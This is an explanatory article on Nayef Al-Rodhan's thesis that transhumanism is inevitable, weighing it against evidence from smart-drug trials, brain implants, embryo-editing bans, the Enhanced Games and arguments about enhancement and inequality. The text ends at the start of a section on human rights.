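# Nayef Al-Rodhan on transhumanism, human enhancement and human destiny

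## The 2011 book and what Al-Rodhan means by human enhancement

Nayef Al-Rodhan is a neuroscientist, philosopher and geostrategist who has held posts at St Antony's College, Oxford, and at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, where he directed a programme on geopolitics and transnational security. His main work on human enhancement, the use of technology to raise the abilities of healthy people, is *The Politics of Emerging Strategic Technologies* (2011). In it he argues that wide-scale enhancement will eventually happen, a thesis he calls "inevitable transhumanism", and that governments should settle the rules before the technologies become uncontrollable. He has since extended the argument in essays, as recently as January 2026.

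### The book

Part I, about 160 pages long, covers new technologies and their effects on relations between states. It has a chapter each on information and communications technology, energy and climate change, health care, biotechnology, genomics, nanotechnology, materials science and artificial intelligence. Each chapter describes the technology, the industry behind it, the existing regulation (or the lack of it) and the geopolitical consequences, in roughly that order.

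Part II is about half as long and contains the material on enhancement. It opens with definitions, sets out the arguments against and for enhancement, and describes the science under the headings of physical, reproductive, and mental and cognitive enhancement. Al-Rodhan then applies his theory of security, the "multi-sum security principle", and ends with the regulatory questions of what should be permissible and who should decide.

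Part I is organized around "emerging strategic technologies", or ESTs. Al-Rodhan defines an EST as a technology whose basic science is understood and which already has some uses, but whose full potential is still untapped for lack of money, market interest or further research. Because this definition is based on stage of development, it covers a wide range, from broadband and blogs in the chapter on information technology to uploading a person's memories and personality to a computer, which he mentions in the introduction. He says there that he will cover nine fields, but he lists eight and the book has eight chapters on them. For altering the human body and mind, he singles out nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology, AI and cognitive science, and he expects most from their convergence, the merging of fields that researchers once pursued separately. He thinks nanotechnology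 and biotechnology could join printing and the steam engine as "general purpose technologies", a term he takes from Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar for a single technology that starts with much room for improvement and ends up with uses almost everywhere.

Much of the general introduction concerns knowledge. Al-Rodhan's theory, "neuro-rational physicalism", is that knowledge comes from sense experience and reason together, that both need interpretation, and that all thought has a physical basis in the brain. He uses it to argue that culture influences the direction of research, because people look for solutions to what their culture has taught them to see as a problem. His example is ageing. Where people value the old for their wisdom, as he thinks they do in China and much of Latin America, scientists have less reason to work on anti-ageing treatments than in Europe and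 North America, where the anti-wrinkle industry is worth billions. He concedes that this is changing rapidly. The example is a little at odds with his thesis of inevitability, since it makes the course of technology depend on local values. He reconciles the two with a theory of motives that all humans share.

The book has rarely been cited in the academic literature. The publisher's page lists 15 citations, which is low for a book from 2011 even if such counts miss some. Johann Roduit, a bioethicist, reviewed it for the journal *Medicine, Health Care and Philosophy*. The publisher quotes only praise from the review, and that praise is for the book as a survey. Roduit recommends it to policymakers as clear, well structured and "a great introduction to each technology", and as a foundation for further analysis. The quoted lines do not endorse the claim that transhumanism is inevitable. James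 Lewis, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, was warmer about Part II and called the discussion of enhancement "engrossing", but this is an endorsement on a publisher's page and carries less weight than a review.

### The line between therapy and enhancement

Al-Rodhan gives his fullest short definition in *Future of Human Enhancement* (2018), an essay for a World Economic Forum white paper on the Arab world. He writes that an enhancement improves performance beyond normal physiology and beyond what a person needs to stay healthy or recover a lost function. Therapy restores damaged or lost functions to normal. A treatment that stops muscles from wasting is therapy, while one that makes a healthy person stronger than is typical for their age group is enhancement. Similarly, a hearing aid is therapy, but an implant that makes hearing far sharper than any human's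 is enhancement. He admits that the distinction is controversial but thinks it is easy to apply in most cases.

Al-Rodhan used the term "enhancement" more loosely in 2011 than he did later. The book's general introduction gives cosmetic surgery, prosthetic limbs and fertility treatments as common examples of technologies that "improve or enhance our human selves". By his later definition, prosthetic limbs and most fertility treatments are therapy.

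Vaccines complicate the distinction between therapy and enhancement. They are given to healthy people, who then resist a disease better than an unvaccinated body normally would. If therapy means restoring what is typical for the species, a vaccine looks like an enhancement, though hardly anyone wants to exclude it from medicine for that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015, substantively revised November 2026) discusses the usual solution, which is to ask whether the intervention addresses a diagnosable disease. Vaccines then count as medicine, while growth hormone for a child with normal hormone levels does not. Vaccines also count as treatment under Al-Rodhan's wording, which includes whatever sustains health. But the disease test makes the distinction depend on what doctors agree to call a disease, and it is not hard to define new ones.

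A memory drug for normal ageing is harder to classify. Suppose a woman of seventy-five remembers as well as most people her age, and a drug restores the memory she had at forty. Under Al-Rodhan's definition, the drug is therapy because it restores a lost function, but it is also an enhancement because she now outperforms her age group, which is the standard he uses in his muscle example. He leans towards calling it an enhancement in *Transhumanism and War* (2015), where he lists gene therapy to block normal ageing among the enhancements he expects soon.

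In practice a drug company would not have to settle the matter. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, regulators would probably approve such a drug for patients with neurological disease, and people with ordinary forgetfulness would then seek it "off-label", for a purpose the regulator never approved. More generally, the entry argues that there are no enhancement technologies as such, only enhancing uses. Ankle surgery, for example, is treatment for an injured cyclist but enhancement for a healthy one who wants an edge. Special rules for enhancement technologies will therefore tend to fail, because nearly every developer can point to a therapeutic use. The philosopher Allen Buchanan replies that the uses are still distinct and that society may treat them differently. That seems right, but regulators would then have to control how a technology is used in pharmacies and clinics,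 which is harder than controlling its development in the laboratory.

### Transhuman and posthuman

At the far end of the scale, a transhuman is a human whose enhancements go beyond the natural limits of the species, and a posthuman has changed so much that the word "human" may no longer apply. Al-Rodhan does not always distinguish the two. In *The Sustainable History Thesis* (2018), he describes "trans- or post-humanism" as the state in which people acquire physical or cognitive abilities beyond those that define their species. But in *Homo HURAQUS 2050 and the Disruptive Techno Convergence Era* (2026), an essay for the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association), he lists them in sequence as "human, transhuman, and even post-human".

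His use of "transhumanism" also differs from a common one. Porter (2017), in *Bioethics and Transhumanism*, describes a political and intellectual movement whose members want people to transform themselves through technology and ultimately become posthuman. Al-Rodhan uses the word for a condition that he expects humanity to reach and seriously worries about. García-Barranquero and Alonso Fernández (2025) want writers to distinguish transhumanism from human enhancement, so that people can judge which scientific promises are viable and deserve support.

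The distinction is useful for reading Al-Rodhan. In *Neurophilosophy and Transhumanism* (2019), on the same blog, he illustrates enhancement with students and office workers who take Adderall, an amphetamine prescribed for attention disorders, to sharpen their focus. A student who concentrates for six hours on Adderall is doing something other people can do without it. The spread of stimulants is therefore evidence that people want enhancement, but much weaker evidence that transhumans are coming.

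### Smart drugs

Al-Rodhan has given rough timescales for what he expects. In September 2015 he said in an interview for the Lifeboat Foundation's *The Imminence of Transhuman Technologies* that "we have about a decade to get our act together", a period that has now passed. In 2018 he wrote that some enhancements might become normal "in a decade or two".

In the 2015 interview he expected cognitive enhancement to come mainly through drugs, including a new kind that would target specific areas of the brain. In *Brain Gain* (2015) he looked forward to drugs and nano-scale delivery systems that would lift memory past its natural capacity. He went further in *The Many Ethical Implications of Emerging Technologies* (*Scientific American*, 2015), imagining a "smart pharmacology" that would supply antidepressants or neuroenhancers whenever a person's dopamine level dropped. He feared people would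 become dependent on it.

He was right about the demand. *Beyond attention* (2026), a paper on methylphenidate and honesty, cites a global survey in which 14% of the general population reported taking drugs for cognitive enhancement in the past year, up from 5% in 2015. Such figures are uncertain, and estimates for the United States range from 2.1% to 58.7% depending on whom the researchers asked, but other surveys also show use rising. The drugs, however, are mostly old ones: methylphenidate (Ritalin), amphetamines, and modafinil, which promotes wakefulness.

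They also seem to do less than their users hope. *Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) tested 40 healthy adults aged 18 to 35 in four sessions at least a week apart. Each participant took single doses of methylphenidate (30 mg), dextroamphetamine (15 mg), modafinil (200 mg) and a placebo, one per session and in varying order, and neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which capsule was which. Ninety minutes after each dose, the participants worked on "knapsack" problems, in which a person sees 10 or 12 items, each with a weight and a value, and has to find the most valuable set that stays under a weight limit. The number of combinations grows so fast with the number of items that trying them at random does not get far, so people need a method. The researchers chose the task for this reason, and because planning a delivery round or a shopping budget has the same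 structure.

Participants worked harder on the drugs but did slightly worse. They solved about half of the problems with or without a drug, and the value of the knapsacks they submitted fell by a small but statistically significant amount. Methylphenidate added about six moves of items into or out of the knapsack per attempt, and dextroamphetamine about seven. On methylphenidate, participants spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones on placebo. The gain in value per move dropped on all three drugs. People with above-average gains per move on placebo tended to fall below average on methylphenidate, and vice versa (the correlation was −0.43). Bowman and colleagues attribute the loss to less systematic search, since the first full knapsack that a participant tried had less in common with the best one. The trial tested single doses, at the high end of clinical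 practice, in people who had never used psychiatric medication, so we can infer little from it about habitual users.

A newer trial measured exam performance, which is closer to what students want from the drugs. Sambeth, Toth and Blokland (2025), in *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting*, had 75 healthy students study four short texts and sit a 60-question exam on them a day later. One group took 20 mg of methylphenidate before studying, another took it before the exam, and a third took only placebo. The average grades, out of 10, were 6.6, 7.0 and 6.4, and the differences were not statistically significant. The title somewhat overstates the result, because with about 25 people in each group and a standard error of roughly 0.3 on each average, the trial could not exclude a benefit of half a point, which would matter to many students.

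An earlier pilot trial in men, *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants* (2020), did find small benefits on particular tasks. Methylphenidate improved memory a day after learning and caffeine improved sustained attention, but modafinil had no significant effect. The three trials suggest that current drugs fall far short of the memory drugs in *Brain Gain*, since they can help a healthy person with some narrow tasks but may hinder complicated thinking.

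### Implants and brain stimulation

Al-Rodhan was more cautious about implants, and his timing has held up better. In the 2015 interview he put brain-machine interfaces more than a decade away. China's medical regulator approved one on 13 March 2026, ten and a half years later. Chu (2026), in *2026 marks critical turning point for BCI technology*, calls it the world's first invasive brain-computer interface cleared for clinical use. The device, NEO, reads signals from the surface of the membrane around the brain and uses them to drive an external aid that moves the hand. Liu Qiyu (2026) reports in *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab* that surgeons in Shanghai performed the first commercial implantation on 13 July, in a patient with hand function impaired by a car accident ten years earlier.

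In the United States, Elon Musk's company Neuralink has put its brain implant into more than 30 people. In November 2026 it announced that the Food and Drug Administration had allowed it to start a pivotal trial, a late-stage trial that can support an application to sell the device. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, notes that the implant remains investigational and does not cure paralysis or ALS, a degenerative nerve disease whose patients may be eligible for the trial. It lets users control a computer by intending to move. Landymore (2026), in *Eye Implant That Restores Vision to the Blind Cleared for Sale*, reports that another company, Science Corp, won approval in July 2026 for European sales of an implant that restores vision to blind people.

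These devices restore or replace a lost function, so none of them enhances anyone in Al-Rodhan's sense. Neuralink's implant gives its first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, another way to do what a working hand does, even though no healthy person can move a cursor with their mind as he does. Musk hopes to go much further and merge humans with machines. Vance, who has followed the company since 2018, does not claim in *The Merge* to know how fast implants will progress. One can easily imagine restoration leading to enhancement. Disability scholars ask whether a powered wheelchair should stop at the distance where a walker would tire, and nobody thinks it should. An implant that restores typing could likewise one day exceed ordinary typing, without its makers ever setting out to enhance anyone.

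In 2015 Al-Rodhan also worried about implantable microchips, which he considered as pressing a concern as stimulants. By 2018 he could cite Three Square Market, an American company that had offered to implant chips the size of a grain of rice in its employees' hands. Most employees volunteered. They could use the chip to open doors and buy lunch, which Al-Rodhan accepted was not yet enhancement.

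Al-Rodhan listed brain stimulation, which passes electric current or magnetic pulses through the skull, among existing methods and made no comparable forecast for it. LaGrandeur (2024), in *The Promise and Peril of Emerging Technology for Brain Enhancement*, still treats the electrical form as an emerging technology, with possible uses in both therapy and enhancement. Enhancements usually begin as treatments, but the Stanford entry describes cases in which researchers tested stimulation on healthy people, to see whether it made them more creative, before using it on patients.

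### Genes and lifespan

The book has a chapter on genomics and discusses reproductive enhancement, and in 2018 Al-Rodhan added genetic therapies that would change how people digest food and use energy. In the 2015 interview, his main concern was what would happen if altered DNA escaped into the biosphere and merged with the DNA of other organisms. For changes that children would inherit, the more immediate obstacle is the risk to the children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy refers to the "checkered career" of human gene therapy and describes the physical risks of any inheritable enhancement as daunting.

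His language on life extension has changed. In May 2015 he listed gene therapy to block normal ageing among the possibilities "available soon". In *Transhumanism and enhanced longevity risks a new age of inequality* (2025), he urges governments to prepare for radically longer lives and perhaps for the end of death, but he opens by asking whether anyone can rewrite the biology of ageing at all. Even a partly successful treatment might disappoint if people spent the added years in frailty.

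## Why he thinks transhumanism is inevitable

Al-Rodhan bases his prediction more on what people want than on what engineers can build. He thinks all humans share a few powerful motives and will adopt any technology that serves those motives well enough, including one that changes what humans are. Faggella (2015), in *The 5 Ps that Will Drive Transhumanism*, quotes him calling it "ironic" that human nature will drive people to change human nature.

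### Emotional amoral egoism and the five motives

Al-Rodhan calls his theory of human nature "emotional amoral egoism". People are emotional because emotion plays a large part in their decisions, even those they consider rational. They are amoral because they have no inborn knowledge of good and evil and acquire their morals from the conditions they live in. They are egoists because they seek first to survive, and then to reach their goals and express who they are.

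He gives his evidence in *A Neuro-Philosophy of Human Nature* (2019), on the Blog of the APA. For emotion, he points to the amygdala, a brain region that helps people learn to fear a harmless signal when something painful tends to follow it. For amorality, he relies mostly on research about stress. Chronic stress shrinks brain circuits involved in pursuing goals, and people under stress are more likely to choose a small reward now over a larger one later. Some studies found that stress made moral decisions more self-centred, while others found that it made people more trusting. He concludes that circumstances decide how moral people are.

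The stress research supports only the narrower claim that fear or exhaustion can make people act selfishly, which they could do even with an inborn sense of fairness. Al-Rodhan himself describes the primatologist Frans de Waal's view that humans descend from highly social ancestors and have always lived in groups, which makes some inborn concern for others quite plausible.

Philosophers have long compared the newborn mind to a *tabula rasa*, or blank slate. Al-Rodhan calls it a "predisposed tabula rasa", blank except for an inborn drive to survive and to do what helps survival. In the interview with Faggella, he compared this drive to a built-in microchip and said that even the most moral person may not behave as others expect when survival is at stake.

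Al-Rodhan calls the motives the "Neuro-P5": power, profit, pleasure, pride and permanency. Permanency covers survival, long life and legacy. Neurochemical gratification connects the five: the brain produces a good feeling when people get what they want, and they then try to keep or intensify that feeling.

His argument for inevitable transhumanism, which he gives most fully in *Neurophilosophy and Transhumanism*, has four premises, though he does not number them:

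1. People seek neurochemical gratification through the five motives.
2. Enhancement technologies serve those motives.
3. People adopt what serves their motives, even against their long-term interest.
4. The technologies will work and will spread.

### Whether there are five motives

In February 2019, Al-Rodhan wrote that "evidence from neuroscience" points to five motivators. Two months later he wrote that he had "theorized" about them with insights from neuroscience, which seems more accurate. He cites studies in which power raises levels of dopamine, a chemical in the brain's reward circuits, and he compares the effect to an addiction. But dopamine is involved in many kinds of reward, so these studies can show that power is rewarding without showing how many basic motives people have.

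The philosopher Bertrand Russell produced a similar list in his 1950 Nobel lecture, without using neuroscience. He thought the politically important desires, beyond the necessities of life, were acquisitiveness, rivalry, vanity and love of power. Acquisitiveness, vanity and love of power are close to Al-Rodhan's profit, pride and power. Al-Rodhan takes the resemblance as a sign that neuroscience has borne Russell out, but it could equally mean that both men started from ordinary observation of people. In *Emotional Amoral Egoism* (2021), he discusses the theories of Freud, Skinner and Maslow, then presents his five motives as "A Theory of Human Motivation", which is a fair description. He also concedes in *Who Are We* (2015) that science may not yet fully understand human nature in neurobiological terms.

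The exact number of motives matters little to his conclusion, which requires only that enhancement could satisfy some strong and widespread desires. A bigger problem is that the list fits almost any behaviour. In 2015 he applied it to "three-parent" embryos, which contain a small amount of a donor's DNA so that the child does not inherit a disease. He attributed the procedure, which is therapy by his own definition, to pride in having a healthy child, pleasure in avoiding faulty DNA and the permanency of a family line. Yet a couple who refused it might also be acting from pride, or from fear for the child's life. If all five motives are at work in every enterprise, as he told Faggella, we cannot use them to predict which enterprises people will choose.

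The motives Al-Rodhan describes are also in some tension with his view that people are born as a nearly blank slate. In *Emotional Amoral Egoism and its Implications for Understanding Conflicts*, an essay for E-International Relations, he says that the brain is hardwired only for survival and that upbringing, social values and systems of government shape the rest. If so, people partly learn what to be proud of, and a society could teach them to be proud of staying as they are.

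### Reasons to refuse

The wish to survive can deter people from enhancement. A paralysed man may accept the risks of brain surgery because an implant could give him back some control over his surroundings. A healthy woman who wants a better memory would face the same risks of bleeding and infection for a much smaller benefit. She may sensibly decline even if she cares only about her own power, profit, pleasure, pride and permanency.

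Emotion can put people off too. In *Is Transhumanism the Most Dangerous Idea in the World?*, Sorgner notes that many people feel disgust at the thought of modifying themselves, and that the American bioethicist Leon Kass finds wisdom in this reaction. Sorgner disagrees, replying that vaccines, anaesthetics and antibiotics were once new as well and that people are now glad of them. Disgust may well fade with familiarity, as Sorgner hopes, but until then this strong feeling works against the technology, and Al-Rodhan's theory gives such feelings a great deal of influence.

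Al-Rodhan's claim that people adopt what serves them even against their long-term interest is certainly true of some people some of the time, as in addiction. It is much less clear that people in general will pursue enhancement "irresistibly and inevitably", as he wrote in 2019. In the global survey of smart drugs mentioned earlier, the large majority of respondents had taken none in the past year, whether from caution, lack of access or lack of interest.

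Competition may be a better explanation of why enhancement would spread. In *The Sustainable History Thesis*, Al-Rodhan gives the example of Olympic doping, where athletes who refuse banned drugs are at a disadvantage against those who take them. Sorgner gives a milder example. Thirty years ago students could hand in handwritten essays, but now they have to use a computer, so even students who dislike computers buy one. This pressure would exist even if Al-Rodhan were wrong about the brain, because it does not require anyone to crave the technology. However, it depends on the rules of the competition, which people can change.

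Based on the record of other technologies, Al-Rodhan expects brain stimulators and implants to become "exponentially more efficient and potent". Computer chips did improve in that way, but smart drugs have not, judging by the trials described above. He also observes that since 2013 about a dozen companies have sold kits for stimulating the brain with electricity, some for as little as $40, although nobody is sure how well they work. The kits are good evidence of demand, but they also show that a product can spread without changing its users very much.

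In *Destiny and Desire*, Blackford (2021) thinks the technologies for radical enhancement are not ready yet but might be soon, given enough money, time and talent. Somebody has to decide to provide these, and governments and professions have sometimes decided not to. Two cases give some idea of how well such restraint lasts.

### Gene-edited babies

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so that later generations inherit the change. It could serve several of the motives Al-Rodhan describes, since it offers parents healthier children and perhaps, one day, more talented ones. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had produced the first gene-edited twins. *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025) summarizes a talk by Hank Greely of Stanford on what followed. China changed its law, and the scientist spent three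 years in jail. He is now free and doing gene-editing research again, without government support.

Most countries still forbid the practice. In May 2025 three gene and cell therapy organizations called for a ten-year global moratorium. According to the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025), they consider the technique unsafe, see no compelling medical need for it, and think the world lacks the regulation and ethical agreement to go ahead. They want stronger legal bans, no funding or academic credit for scientists who break them, and limits on access to the equipment.

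They repeated the call that November, after reports that companies were trying to make the practice respectable. ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) lists the unsolved risks, including edits in the wrong place and embryos in which only some cells carry the change. It also warns that such ventures could lead the public to lose trust in genetic medicine as a whole. The organizations represent companies that sell gene therapies for existing patients, so in this case the profit motive partly favors restraint. Smith and Hunt made the same case in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (August 2026).

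Startups interested in embryo editing also support Al-Rodhan's view that transhumanism is inevitable. Undark (2026) names three that were considering it in 2025: Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive. One enthusiast predicted that historians would look back on a conference about the subject as the moment when "humans seized control of their own evolution as a species". Two of the three startups soon closed, because of money and internal conflict according to a report carried by the Center for Genetics and Society. But Cathy Tie, who co-founded Manhattan Genomics, then founded Origin Genomics. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reports that the new company is testing its technology on cells in New York and hopes to show that the benefits of correcting disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks.

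The science is improving as well. Moran's *Columbia researchers use base editing to modify human embryo genome* describes a method that makes precise changes without cutting both strands of the DNA, which avoids the chromosome damage caused by the older CRISPR method. The case for the moratorium rests heavily on safety, so it will weaken if methods like this one succeed.

Restraint has therefore held for eight years, but partly for reasons that may not last. Al-Rodhan can say that the bans have only delayed the inevitable, which is hard to refute because he gives no date by which edited children should be common, so any period without them counts as a delay. The lack of a date also makes the prediction less useful to a government, which needs to know whether it has ten years or a hundred to prepare.

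### Doping and the Enhanced Games

Doping bans have restrained athletes less well, as the Olympic scandals show. In May 2026 a company held the Enhanced Games in Las Vegas, where athletes could take drugs that other competitions forbid. It paid $250,000 for a win and a $1 million bonus for beating a world record. Muller (2026), in *Enhanced Games*, reports that, according to the organizers, 38 of the 42 competitors had doped under medical supervision for eight weeks. The organizers expected athletes to break several records.

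At the Enhanced Games, the Greek swimmer Kristian Gkolomeev swam 50 metres freestyle in 20.81 seconds, 0.07 seconds faster than the official record. He was also wearing a type of swimsuit that the Olympics ban, so drugs may not fully explain his time. Bangor University's *The Enhanced Games set out to transform sport* (2026), an academic's comment on the event, describes it as "transhumanism in practice" and notes that Gkolomeev had swum a similar time at a demonstration the year before. Athletes who said they were clean won three of the 22 events. One of them, the sprinter Fred Kerley, ran 100 metres in 9.97 seconds, much slower than both his own best of 9.76 and Usain Bolt's record of 9.58. Shares in the event's parent company lost nearly half their value within days.

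The organizers offered money, drugs and legal freedom together, and the results were close to what athletes achieve under the ordinary rules. None of this shows that steroids do not work, because the event was not an experiment, the clean winners may already have been better athletes, and eight weeks is a short time.

The money did attract interest. *Hunter Armstrong On Racing Clean At Enhanced Games* (Stewart, 2026) reports that eight national-team swimmers, including world champions and Olympic gold medallists, asked Armstrong how to enter the next Enhanced Games. Armstrong says he won the 50 metres backstroke without drugs, so the swimmers may not have been asking about doping.

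Sports authorities still have some power over such athletes because they decide which results count. World Aquatics, which governs swimming, called the event a "circus", and Gkolomeev's time will not enter the record books. A swimmer who wants to be remembered as the fastest in the world still has to follow the official rules. The gene therapy organizations are trying something similar by asking journals and funders to shun anyone who edits embryos for reproduction. In both cases, the institutions use people's pride and wish for a legacy to hold enhancement back.

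### From some enhancement to a new kind of human

Al-Rodhan's weaker claim is that some enhancements will spread among healthy people, as stimulants already have. His stronger claim is that enhancement will change humans so much that future generations no longer resemble us.

Al-Rodhan has been less consistent about the strong claim. In the 2011 book, he said that wide-scale enhancement was a question of when, not if. In 2018 he wrote that people would "most likely" pursue technologies that serve the five motives, and that transhumanism was a question of "when" *more than* "if". In February 2019 he was much firmer, writing that future humans "will no longer resemble past and present humans". *Human enhancement and the ethical challenges of transhumanism*, a 2023 article for Research Features, repeats that sentence almost word for word but changes "will" to "might". It still calls the emergence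 of enhanced humans "unstoppable", so he had softened only the strong claim. His January 2026 essay for the Blog of the APA is similarly cautious, referring to technologies that "may redefine what it means to be human".

The change was good because the evidence for the weak claim gives little support to the strong one. The philosopher Nicholas Agar, whom Blackford discusses, distinguishes moderate enhancement, which takes people to about the best that humans can now do, from radical enhancement, which takes them far beyond it. Bolt's speed is one of Agar's benchmarks. Blackford adds that a drug-assisted 100 metres in 9.2 seconds would be borderline, while running like a cheetah would clearly be radical. By this standard, the enhancement at the Enhanced Games was moderate at most.

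Al-Rodhan connects the two claims by arguing that enhancement is self-reinforcing, because each gain in gratification creates a demand for "more and more invasive and powerful interventions". Some drug users do need larger doses for the same effect, but many other people improve themselves once and then stop. People who have laser surgery to correct their eyesight, for example, do not usually go on to seek better than normal vision. Agar favours moderate enhancement but rejects radical enhancement, and thinks that people who fully understood the radical kind would prefer to stay much as they are. If he is right, demand could level off long before anyone became posthuman.

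### Critics, advocates and the authentic self

Most writers on enhancement argue about whether people should want it. Blackford groups Kass with Francis Fukuyama and Michael Sandel as "bioconservatives", who are sceptical of remaking humans or even repelled by it. Fukuyama called transhumanism the most dangerous idea in the world, partly because he feared for social justice. Sorgner relates that Nick Bostrom, on the other side, argues that many people would be better off as posthumans. Julian Savulescu argues that parents who use IVF have a moral duty to choose the embryo with the best chance of a good life.

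Al-Rodhan shares the advocates' expectations and many of the critics' fears. He accepts that moderate enhancement may do little harm or even some good, but he worries about excess, which he calls hedonism and regards as a long-term threat to humanity. He also thinks both sides pay too little attention to how strongly enhancement will tempt people.

He makes this point about a dispute over authenticity between the philosophers Carl Elliott and David DeGrazia. Elliott finds two competing ideals in American culture. Self-creation is the freedom to make oneself into almost anything, while authenticity sets some limits, such as not forgetting where one comes from. A shy man who takes a drug that makes him outgoing might say that he has created himself, but Elliott worries that the drug has altered part of his identity. DeGrazia asks what is wrong with that if the man freely agreed to it, and considers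 the idea of an untouchable "true self" rather romantic, since people change how they think, decide and communicate through other choices all the time.

Al-Rodhan replies that this discussion overlooks the pull of gratification. His reply is strongest against DeGrazia, who relies on free consent. If the shy man keeps taking the drug because he can no longer bear to be without it, his consent counts for less. But Al-Rodhan thinks gratification motivates human choices generally. The man might have joined a theatre group because applause feels good, and everyone would accept that he had consented to that. To answer DeGrazia, Al-Rodhan would have to show that enhancements overpower people's judgement in a way that ordinary pleasures do not. That is plausible for an addictive drug but much less so for a one-time gene therapy. His own theory also counts the wish to express one's authentic self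 as part of egoism, so some people will refuse the drug for the reason Elliott gives.

### Regulating an irresistible drive

The main objection to Al-Rodhan's argument is that it seems to leave nothing for regulators to do. If the drive to pursue enhancement is irresistible, laws against it will fail. Yet he often claims, in close succession, that the drive is irresistible and that such laws can succeed. He ends the 2023 article by calling enhanced humans unstoppable and, two sentences later, demanding urgent regulation.

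He answers that institutions can channel a drive they cannot remove. He compares enhancement with political power, which he considers as intoxicating as a drug. Rulers who have it want more, and will do terrible things to keep it. No constitution has rid politicians of ambition, but checks and balances, transparency and accountability limit what they can do. He thinks good government can restrain the other four motives in much the same way.

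This is a reasonable answer, and the two test cases give it some support. But it means giving up part of the thesis. If institutions can decide which enhancements people use and how far they go, then only the desire for enhancement and some of its milder results are inevitable. Whether future humans still resemble us would depend on the institutions. The people who run them have the same five motives as everyone else, and Al-Rodhan told Faggella that companies are the last ones he would expect to want regulation.

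## Enhanced and unenhanced people: inequality, rights and war

Inequality is the harm from enhancement that Al-Rodhan describes most often. He expects it within societies, in human rights law and between states. These inequalities have different causes, so a remedy for one, such as cheaper drugs, may do nothing for another.

### Superior and inferior people

In 2018 Al-Rodhan warned that enhancement could bring back the ranking of people as superior and inferior, which societies have long based on ethnicity, religion, politics and gender. He expects people to confuse enhanced ability with merit. Someone who learned a language in a week with an implant might seem more deserving than someone who took three years, even though the slower learner did far more work.

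Thomas (2024), in *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, argues that the idea of enhancement largely depends on hierarchical thinking. Calling a change an enhancement implies that some states are better than others, but we can rank abilities without ranking people. Glasses improve eyesight, and nobody concludes that short-sighted people are inferior. The history of racial hierarchies is better evidence for Al-Rodhan's view. They lasted for centuries even though they were based on invented or irrelevant differences, and enhancement would give people who want to feel superior a real difference.

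In his 2025 essay on longevity, Al-Rodhan describes a future humanity divided by wealth into the biologically "baseline" and the technologically "augmented". He fears that older elites would keep power and wealth for longer, blocking the next generation.

Constitutions can deal with part of this problem without restricting medicine. A president limited to two four-year terms leaves office after eight years even if she lives to 150. Often only death removes a dictator, so the worry is most serious in countries with weak institutions. Wealth would be harder to deal with, because inheritance taxes raise little if hardly anyone dies. Governments would have to tax large fortunes while their owners were alive.

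Al-Rodhan compares longevity treatments to nuclear weapons, which created a hierarchy of states. But a pill against ageing might well spread as antibiotics did. He points out in the same essay that average life expectancy worldwide was barely above 30 at the start of the twentieth century and more than doubled in the next hundred years, largely thanks to sanitation, vaccines, antibiotics and modern medicine. These reached most of the world, while only a few states have nuclear weapons. Al-Rodhan could reply that even a temporary lead would matter. The first people to take the pill would gain power and money while others could not afford it, and because they would live longer, they could still use both after the price fell.

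Al-Rodhan (2019) gives another reply about smart drugs in *The Runaway Train of Cognitive Enhancement*. Even if everyone could get them, he says, employers would probably push the overworked harder and people who stayed unenhanced would fall behind. The harm would then come from competition, so lower prices would not help. He admits that such problems are still hypothetical, since only small sections of society use potent enhancers.

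### A student with several jobs

Al-Rodhan does not think enhancement is always unfair. In his 2019 essay for the Blog of the APA, he imagines a student from a precarious background who works several jobs to pay for her studies. She takes a drug to learn faster and make up for the hours she spends at work. He asks whether this would really be unfair or dishonest, and clearly doubts it.

The answer depends on the price of the drug and on who else takes it. Suppose students have 40 hours a week for study and she spends 15 of them in paid work, leaving 25. A richer classmate studies all 40. The drug makes one hour of study worth 1.6 ordinary hours. If it costs money, she must work extra hours to pay for it, while he pays out of an allowance.

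| Who takes the drug | Weekly price, in hours of her wages | Her study, in ordinary hours | His study, in ordinary hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 25 | 40 |
| Only she does | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Only she does | 5 | 32 | 40 |
| Both do | 5 | 32 | 64 |
| Both do | 0 | 40 | 64 |

If only she takes the drug and it is free, she catches up with her classmate. This is hard to call cheating, since she gains only what his family's money already gave him. If the drug costs five hours' wages, she still benefits but remains behind him. Above about nine hours' wages, she would learn less than she would without it.

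If both students take the drug for free, both learn more, but the gap between them grows from 15 hours to 24. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, reports a proposal to give every exam-taker free access to cognitive enhancers, much as some schools provide computers during exam week. That would stop rich students from gaining an advantage by buying the drugs, but it would not make up for the poorer student's missing 15 hours.

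Al-Rodhan's warning about people falling behind applies mainly to competitions for limited places. If a student is competing for one of a hundred places at a medical school, a drug that everyone takes leaves her about where she started. But if she wants to learn nursing and the pass mark is fixed, the drug makes her better off. Roache argues in *Enhancement and Cheating* (2008) that there is a clear case for banning enhancers only if the whole value of education lies in the competition for qualifications.

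The table assumes that the drug helps both students equally, which may be wrong. In *Implications of the Inverted U Phenomenon for the Bioethical Principle of Justice*, Tapia Moreno (2018) considers what follows if enhancers have an "inverted U" effect, improving performance up to a point and then worsening it. In that case, people who start low may gain while people near their best lose, as seemed to happen with methylphenidate in the knapsack experiment described earlier. Such drugs could narrow differences in ability. But the student in the example lacks time and may be very able, so a drug that mostly helps weak performers might do little for her.

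Some critics object that giving stimulants to healthy but disadvantaged students treats a social problem, such as bad schools, as if it were a medical one. Ray rejects this objection in *Not Just "Study Drugs" for the Rich* and defends stimulants as a way to create opportunities for these students. A grant would be better for a student who works several jobs, because it would give her back her time without side effects. But she can't control whether she gets one, and until she does, taking a safe and effective drug would be reasonable.

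### Human rights

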